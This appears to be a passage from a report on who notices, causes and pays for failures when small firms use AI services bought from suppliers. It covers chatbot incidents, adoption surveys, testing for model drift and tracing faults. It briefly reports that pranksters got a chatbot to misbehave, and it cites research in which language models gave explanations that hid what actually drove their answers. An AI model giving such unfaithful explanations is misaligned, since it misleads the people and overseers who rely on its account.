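Kaseya sells software that IT firms use to manage their clients' computers remotely. On 2 July 2021, criminals used a flaw in one of its products, VSA, to spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until somebody pays. The flaw was already documented but Kaseya had not yet patched it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Large-scale ransomware attack via managed service providers likely to have significant impact* (2021).

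Kaseya (2021) announced that ransomware attackers had breached only about 50 of its more than 35,000 customers. But about 35 of those were IT firms with their own clients, according to *Kaseya Ransomware Attack 'Going to Be Another SolarWinds'* (Gately, 2021). Kaseya estimated that the attack compromised 800 to 1,500 small businesses, or roughly 23 to 43 for each of those IT firms. Its customers typically serve dentists' offices, small accountants and local restaurants. Dark Reading reported that one IT firm, VelzArt, had 200 to 300 affected clients, so the true total may be higher.

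Kaseya described the impact as limited, and less than 0.2% of the 800,000 to 1,000,000 small businesses that its customers manage were affected. That small share doesn't help a dentist who can't open the appointment book and may never have heard of Kaseya.

Kaseya shut down the servers it hosted, but there was no evidence that the attackers had reached anyone through them. The victims ran VSA on their own machines, and Kaseya could only advise them to switch it off, according to *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The supplier of a bundled AI service hosts everything, so it can introduce or correct a mistake for all 300 clients at once.

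### Who noticed, and who could stop it

| | Tessa | Watsonville | Kaseya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the fault arose | The model layer, when the supplier added generative AI | Mainly the supplier's instructions and filters | The supplier's software |
| Who noticed | Outsiders who tried the chatbot | Members of the public, then the supplier | Sources inside and outside Kaseya |
| Who stopped it | The client | The supplier | Kaseya for its own servers; customers for theirs |
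| Who was blamed in public | The client and the supplier | The dealer, the supplier and the pranksters | The criminals and Kaseya |
| Who paid | No compensation reported | Nobody, as there was no sale | Kaseya's statement does not mention compensation |

In both chatbot cases the supplier's monitoring detected a surge in traffic, but neither company is known to have had an alarm triggered by the chatbot's answers. A traffic alarm would miss failure A, because one caller who smells gas at eight in the evening does not cause a surge. The assistant would log an ordinary call and booking, and the caller might be the first person to realise that something was wrong.

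As the client, NEDA could not change how Tessa composed its answers, but it could take the chatbot down, and it did so within a day. The heating firm's owner could also stop its service by sending calls back to a person, but only if somebody had told the owner about the gas call. The other 299 clients would still depend on the supplier.

A small firm can be the first to be blamed for a fault it did not cause. The Watsonville dealer had bought a chatbot that several hundred others also used, yet its name was the one in the headlines. General Motors, which makes Chevrolets, contacted The Autopian to stress that individual dealers had signed up for a third party's tool. A boiler manufacturer would probably respond in the same way if the heating firm's AI service went wrong.

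### What the records leave out

Tessa and the Watsonville chatbot became famous partly by luck. NEDA's decision to close its helpline drew journalists and critics to its website, and people found the Watsonville chatbot's offer of a car for a dollar funny. Without the scandal in May 2023, the public might never have heard of Ostroff's complaint the previous October, which was quietly resolved with a repair. The answer that Rauws says he fixed in early 2023 is even less known, since NEDA's own chief executive can't identify it.

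Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Corporate reporting does little to fill the gap. Companies disclosed fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents in SEC filings, which small private firms don't make. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

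Of the heating firm's three failures, only A would be likely to enter a database, and only if a local newspaper covered the injury and mentioned the assistant.

The databases can also be misleading about who did what. The AI Incident Database's *Cass* page lists Cass as both developer and deployer of Tessa, while its *Chevrolet of Watsonville* page lists the dealer as a party affected by its own chatbot. Calling Cass the deployer is defensible if NEDA never chose to use generative AI. But the dealer had signed up for an AI chatbot and put it on its website, so it would probably be the deployer under the AI Act's definition. Allmendinger and colleagues were right not to rely on the databases' own labels.

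Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many small firms use these services. If telephone assistants were linked to 20 injuries, the rate would be an alarming 2% with 1,000 assistants in use, but only 0.02% with 100,000, which might be lower than the rate for human receptionists.

The rates that Cass and Fullpath's clients could cite can't be used to estimate how often an assistant mishandles a call about gas. The 0.1% for Tessa is a share of messages, and the 1% for Fullpath is a share of attempts to make the chatbot misbehave. Both come from unusual periods when many people were testing the systems, and neither is independent of the companies involved. An estimate would require a sample of ordinary calls about gas and a check of each answer. The supplier has the recordings but little reason to publish the result.

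## Surveys of small firms and tests of whether a fault can be traced

Official surveys now give a fair idea of how many small firms use AI, which is needed to estimate a failure rate. Other surveys cover what owners know about the rules. Finding out which layer caused a particular failure requires technical tests, and most of those need records that a client doesn't have.

### How many small firms use AI

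About 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). Small firms use it much less than large ones. The table combines figures from the OECD (2026), Ireland's CSO, the research note *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026), the Latvian statistics office's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026), and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

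| Place and year | Small firms | Large firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD countries, 2025 | 17.4% | 52.0% | 20.2% |
| Ireland, 2025 | 17.2% | 57.7% | 20.2% |
| Germany, 2025 | 23.1% | 57.0% | 26.0% |
| Latvia, 2026 | 15.3% | 62.9% | 18.5% |
| United States, to May 2026 | Under 20% (up to four staff) | 37% (at least 250 staff) | 19.8% |

European statisticians normally count firms with 10 to 49 employees as small and leave out smaller ones, so a heating firm with twelve staff only just qualifies.

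These figures go out of date quickly. In Finland, the share of firms using AI rose by 17 percentage points in a year, to 55% in spring 2026, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). The OECD found that AI use in construction, which in official statistics usually includes heating installers, grew by 59% in 2025. But the U.S. Census Bureau found no significant change in AI use among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026.

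Other surveys give very different numbers, mostly because their samples and questions differ. In Britain, a government survey that Technopolis Group helped to run in early 2025 found that 16% of businesses used AI. DSIT's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) puts the figure at 41%, but only among businesses that handle digitised data. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports that 21% of 1,320 micro and small firms used AI regularly, and 6% had built it into daily work across the business. Google, Sage, Dell and Square were partners in that research, according to Enterprise Nation's *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs*, and all four sell technology to small firms.

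The Irish figures differ even more. A survey by the law firm Arthur Cox found that 97% of companies used AI, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Many firms ‘unclear on AI obligations’* (2025). Trinity College Dublin's *AI Economy in Ireland 2026* (2026), produced with Microsoft Ireland, found AI in active use at 42% of organisations with fewer than 250 staff. Arthur Cox surveyed people in IT, legal, compliance and executive jobs, and the Trinity report surveyed 250 senior technology decision-makers. A firm with no technical staff has nobody in most of those jobs, so the official figure of 17% is probably a better guide to firms like the heating company.

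None of these figures counts bundled services. The closest evidence is *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026), an OECD survey of 2,018 small and medium-sized firms. It found that 61% used AI, and that 76% of those were "novices" who relied on simple off-the-shelf tools for isolated tasks. The firms came from online platforms such as Amazon and Rakuten, so they were already used to digital tools. Japan supplied 1,376 of the responses and Finland 23, but the averages give each country equal weight, so one Finnish response counts as much as about sixty Japanese ones.

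A Eurobarometer poll from October 2026 covers two uses that resemble the heating firm's. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports 47% for customer service and client relations. Companies also use these systems to monitor staff and plan shifts, but 90% said that people take the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. However, a manager who interviews only the five applicants with the highest scores could also truthfully say that people take the decisions.

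### Skills, policies and the AI Act

Few small firms prepare their staff for the AI they use. OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* is the best source here because it surveyed a representative sample of more than 5,000 firms in seven countries. In late 2024, 31% of them used generative AI. At most a third of those firms trained their staff, set internal guidelines or looked into the legal issues.

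DSIT found that 17% of British businesses using AI had no policy on it. The others did not necessarily have a formal written policy, since even among large businesses only 56% had one. The Trinity College Dublin researchers found that large Irish organisations were no better than small ones at developing AI policies, and that most organisations had minimal oversight of their AI.

In the survey by Bianchini and colleagues, 32% of small firms searched the internet when they needed digital skills, 29% hired consultants, 24% asked people they knew and 21% asked generative AI. Nearly half had minimal or no security measures. Very few commissioned outside audits, although several AI frameworks and rules assume that someone will commission them.

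Checking AI properly also costs money. FORSEE's *Digital SMEs' perspectives on the economic viability of AI* (2026) draws on interviews with 20 digital companies in 12 EU countries. The companies found subscriptions cheap, but testing, maintenance and checking outputs added to their costs. If technology companies notice these extra costs, small firms in other trades, such as heating, will notice them too.

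Small firms know even less about the AI Act. *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act* reports that half of the 651 entrepreneurs the Dutch Chamber of Commerce (KVK) surveyed in June 2025 did not know the Act existed. Only 7% were well informed, and 2–3% were preparing for it. The sample included many people who work alone and may never have a high-risk system, so some of them had little reason to prepare. But four in ten did not know whether the Act would affect them, and those owners are unlikely to read the instructions for a ranking tool with Article 26 in mind.

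Larger or better-advised companies seem to understand their obligations somewhat better. In the Arthur Cox survey, 25% of Irish companies were unclear about theirs. Both surveys are from mid-2025, before the EU postponed the high-risk rules, but more recent polling suggests that the confusion persists. In the October 2026 Eurobarometer, 49% of companies named legal uncertainty as a barrier to using AI, and 48% named a lack of expertise.

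### Whom clients and the public hold responsible

Even IT professionals often don't know how cloud companies divide responsibility with their customers. IT Brew's *More than half of IT professionals aren’t familiar with the shared responsibility* (2024) reports on a survey of 131 IT and security staff at companies of all sizes, in which 49% knew the term "shared responsibility model". Even if the sample had been random, the margin of error would have been about nine percentage points. Adam Rocker, a director at OPSWAT, the security company that commissioned the survey with F5, thought respondents might know the idea without knowing its name.

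In an older survey, Centrify, another security company, asked over 700 people in the United States, Canada and Britain who was responsible for securing privileged access, the powerful accounts that can change a whole system. According to My TechDecisions, 60% wrongly believed it was the cloud provider. Both results need some caution, because companies that sell security products benefit when customers learn that they are less protected than they thought. The surveys also concern passwords and hackers, so they may be weak evidence of who a café owner thinks is responsible for a wrong answer on the phone.

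Nick Franklin of the security company Fortra told IT Brew that customers should ask their suppliers, "What are we responsible for that you are not?" He said he rarely heard anyone ask this when he worked in managed services. That is one man's recollection, but it fits Petri's claim that clients assume their IT firm has taken care of AI. Petri recommends putting the division of responsibility in the contract.

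*Unaware, unfunded, untrained and unsupported* (Rombaldo Junior, Becker and Johnson, 2023) reviews the research on cybersecurity at small firms. The review, since updated to cover studies up to 2024, began with 1,090 studies and kept 132. Those studies mostly attribute weak security to low awareness, limited knowledge and lack of money. The reviewers suspect that limited knowledge causes the other two, because an owner who doesn't understand a risk won't notice it or spend money on it.

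They also found much repetition in the field. Many papers state that attacks on small firms are rising, for example, but add no new evidence, and only six of the studies provided quantitative data. The conclusion about knowledge is plausible and agrees with the AI surveys, but the evidence for it is weaker than 132 papers would suggest.

Experiments on blame have mostly compared people with machines. In *Who Gets the Blame for Service Failures?* (2020), Leo and Huh described a service failure to participants and varied whether a robot or a human had provided the service. Participants blamed the robot less than the human, because they thought it had less control over the task, but they blamed the firm more when it had used a robot. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about crashes in cars driven jointly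 by a human and a computer. When both had made an error, participants blamed the human more, much as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict.

Neither experiment included a separate supplier whom participants could blame. If the results carry over to failure A, callers will blame the heating firm more than if a receptionist had given the advice. But that might change if they learned that another company had written the instructions. An experiment could test this cheaply by telling half the participants about the supplier.

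### How answers can change when the client changes nothing

When a client notices that its assistant has started giving worse answers, the client has often changed nothing. The supplier may have rewritten the assistant's standing instructions or moved to a cheaper model. The model developer may have updated the model without changing its name. A hosting company may have started storing the model's numbers less precisely, which saves money and can slightly alter the answers.

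In an early study of the problem, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while the older and cheaper GPT-3.5 improved from 50% to 76%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

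The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of ability. For example, the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, so the test counted programs as failures even if they would have run without the marks. This distinction matters when judging whether GPT-4 had become less capable, but it matters less to a firm whose booking form stops working because the assistant now writes dates differently.

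A more recent case shows that answers can get worse even when the model has not changed. In September 2025 Anthropic published *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, about faults in the systems that run its Claude models. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third affected how the system picked the next word.

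Anthropic took weeks to diagnose the three faults because they overlapped and produced different symptoms on different machines. Its usual tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. If the developer needed weeks, a supplier further down the chain would have struggled to find the cause, and a client would have had almost no chance.

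A single bad answer also doesn't prove that anything changed, because most AI systems pick their words partly at random. Answers vary even with that randomness turned off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines asked one model the same question 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. They differed because of how the servers grouped requests. The gas caller's bad answer could therefore have depended slightly on how many other people were using the system that evening.

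### Detecting a changed model from outside

Because answers vary, a test for change has to compare many of them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out a way to check whether an online service runs the model it advertises. It works roughly like this:

1. The tester picks a set of questions, say 25.
2. The tester asks a trusted copy of the model each question ten times, which gives 250 reference answers.
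3. The tester puts the same questions to the service, also ten times each.
4. A program compares every pair of answers to the same question and counts how many positions in the text match.
5. The program calculates a score, *D = S(service, service) + S(reference, reference) − 2 × S(service, reference)*, where *S* is the average similarity between answers from the two groups.
6. The program shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the score, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times.

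If the service runs the same model, its answers should resemble the reference answers about as much as they resemble each other, and *D* should be close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within each group but 0.45 between them. Then *D* is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.45, or 0.30. If fewer than 50 of the 1,000 shuffles produce a *D* that high, the tester concludes that the models differ, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

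With ten answers per question, the test caught a typical alteration about 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's released versions. Compressing a model to save money would produce the same result, and so might an honest mistake, so this doesn't prove that the 11 had cheated customers or that their answers were worse.

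Later work has improved on this. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that tracks the probabilities a model gives to its possible next words and needs only one word of output per query. It can detect a very small amount of retraining at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but only if the service reveals those probabilities. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that tests relying on text alone are poor at detecting subtle substitutions of one model for another. A dishonest service could also make detection harder by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. The paper discusses special hardware that can prove which program it is running, but using it would require the hosting company's cooperation.

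The heating firm could hardly use any of this. It doesn't know which model it should be getting and has no trusted copy to compare with. The supplier's standing instructions would also shape every answer, so a mismatch might come from the instructions rather than the model. The firm could compare this month's answers with last month's, but that would take 250 phone calls and show only that something had changed. The supplier is much better placed to run the tests, because it knows which model it ordered from the developer or a cloud company, can automate the questions, and can spread the cost over all its clients.

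### Finding the step that went wrong

An AI assistant may take a dozen steps to handle a request, such as reading a document, checking a calendar, passing part of the job to another AI agent and writing a reply. Researchers have tried using AI to read the log of a failed task and identify the step that caused the failure.

The best-known benchmark is from Zhang, Yin and colleagues' *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They collected failure logs from 127 systems, each made up of several AI agents, and human experts marked the agent and the step at fault. The step at fault is the earliest one where a correction would have turned the failure into a success.

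The researchers tried three ways of using a language model to find the error. The model could read the whole log at once, go through it one step at a time, or repeatedly halve it. The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Reading the whole log worked better for finding the agent, and going step by step worked better for finding the step.

*Abduct, Act, Predict* (West et al., 2025) soon improved on those scores by asking the model to guess the hidden cause of a failure, propose the smallest correction, and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This method found the right step in 47% of logs from automatically generated systems and 29% of logs from more complex, hand-built ones. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than those in either study and would probably do better. But even with 90% accuracy, the method would identify the wrong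 step in one case in ten, which matters when £80,000 depends on the answer.

A better score would not fix the problem with the definition. In failure A, correcting any one of the website, the list of urgent words or the standing instructions might have prevented the injury. Under the benchmark's rule, blame goes to whichever appeared first in the log, so the client would be blamed if the assistant happened to read the website first. The rule is reasonable for labelling experimental data, but it is a poor way to decide how much each party should pay.

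Asking the assistant why it gave a particular answer is also an unreliable way for an owner to find out. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, but the reasons they gave didn't mention the pattern. A ranking tool could likewise mark down a 58-year-old because of age and give "recent experience" as the reason.

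### The records that would explain failure C

A proper investigation of failure C would need the following records.

| Record | What it could reveal | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, with dates | Whether the scores shifted when the model did | Supplier; only the developer may know of changes made under the same name |
| Standing and scoring instructions, in every version | Whether they favoured recent qualifications | Supplier |
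| The client's settings on the day | Whether the firm had asked for a certain kind of applicant | Supplier; the client can keep screenshots |
| Retrieved documents, as the system read them | Whether dates of birth or "young and energetic" reached the model | Supplier; the client has the originals |
| Tool calls | Which mailbox and files the system opened, and whether it failed to read some CVs | Supplier, and sometimes the mailbox company |
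| Scores for all applicants | Whether older people scored lower | Supplier; the client may see only the current list |
| Change log | What the supplier altered, and when | Supplier |
| Interview notes | Whether the manager ever overruled the scores | Client |

The supplier holds nearly all of these. The AI Act's duty to keep logs does not entitle the client to a copy, and a court can order the supplier to disclose only what still exists.

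With these records, the supplier could rerun the ranking and change one thing at a time. Suppose it tests pairs of CVs that are identical except for clues about age, and the CV that suggests an older applicant scores 8 points lower on average. If deleting the line about recent qualifications from the instructions cuts the gap to 1 point, the instructions were mostly to blame. If deleting that line has no effect but switching to a different model closes the gap, the model was to blame. If the gap closes only when the supplier removes the firm's job advert, the client would have to account for the advert. If any one of several changes would close the gap, the causes worked together, and testing can't single out one as responsible.

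This works only while the old model is still available. Developers sometimes retire models within about a year, and a rejected applicant's claim could take longer to reach an expert. A supplier that saved every score but not what it needed to reproduce them could show what had happened but couldn't explain why.

The ranking may also have come from a tool other than the supplier's. The Trinity College Dublin survey found that 82% of respondents knew of employees who used free or public AI tools for work. In organisations that banned such tools, 39% said employees used them anyway. If the heating firm's manager had pasted the CVs into a public chatbot, the supplier's logs would show nothing wrong, and the firm would be looking for the fault in the wrong system. Petri recommends that clients keep a list of approved AI tools, which would at least narrow the search.

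### Twenty questions a week

A client that can't get the supplier's records can still make some of its own. The heating firm could write 20 test questions, note what a good answer to each would include, and try them every week. Ten could be phone calls about emergencies, such as a smell of gas, a headache near the boiler or water dripping onto a socket. The other ten could be invented job applications.

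How soon the calls would reveal a problem depends on how often the assistant gets such questions wrong:

| Share of emergency calls answered badly | Chance of catching it in one week (10 calls) | Chance of catching it in four weeks (40 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 8% | 27% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% |
| 16% | 83% | Over 99% |

(The figures assume that each call is equally likely to go wrong. The first and last rows use the shares of requests that Anthropic's routing fault affected, though many of those requests still got good answers.)

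The calls would therefore reveal a missing rule about gas quickly, since the assistant would probably get most gas questions wrong, but they could easily miss a rare fault for months. Repeating the calls matters because the Tessa case showed how unreliable an old test becomes once the supplier has changed the product.

The firm should also save a dated copy of its settings and web pages each week. If the assistant handled all ten calls well on 2 November but failed four of them on 9 November, and the firm's settings and pages were the same on both days, the fault almost certainly lies with the supplier or a company the supplier relies on. The firm still wouldn't know whether the model or the instructions had changed, but it would have evidence that its own settings and pages hadn't. Most clients couldn't offer that evidence in a dispute.

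Cost could be an obstacle. Ten test calls a week is about 43 a month, and Jobber's basic price covers only 30 conversations, so the client would pay extra to check the supplier's work. A supplier could easily exempt test calls from the allowance.

The firm has too few real applicants to reveal failure C, but it can invent enough to test for it. Ten invented applications make five pairs. Both applications in a pair list the same skills and years of experience, but one says the applicant's apprenticeship ended in 1986 and the other says 2012. If the assistant had no preference and never gave equal scores, there would be a 1 in 32 chance of the younger applicant scoring higher in all five pairs. Using the same pairs every week would show whether the ranking had changed, while new pairs would give better evidence about bias in general. If the younger applicant scores higher every time, the owner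 should stop using the scores and send the pairs to the supplier, which could run the same test on 500 pairs.
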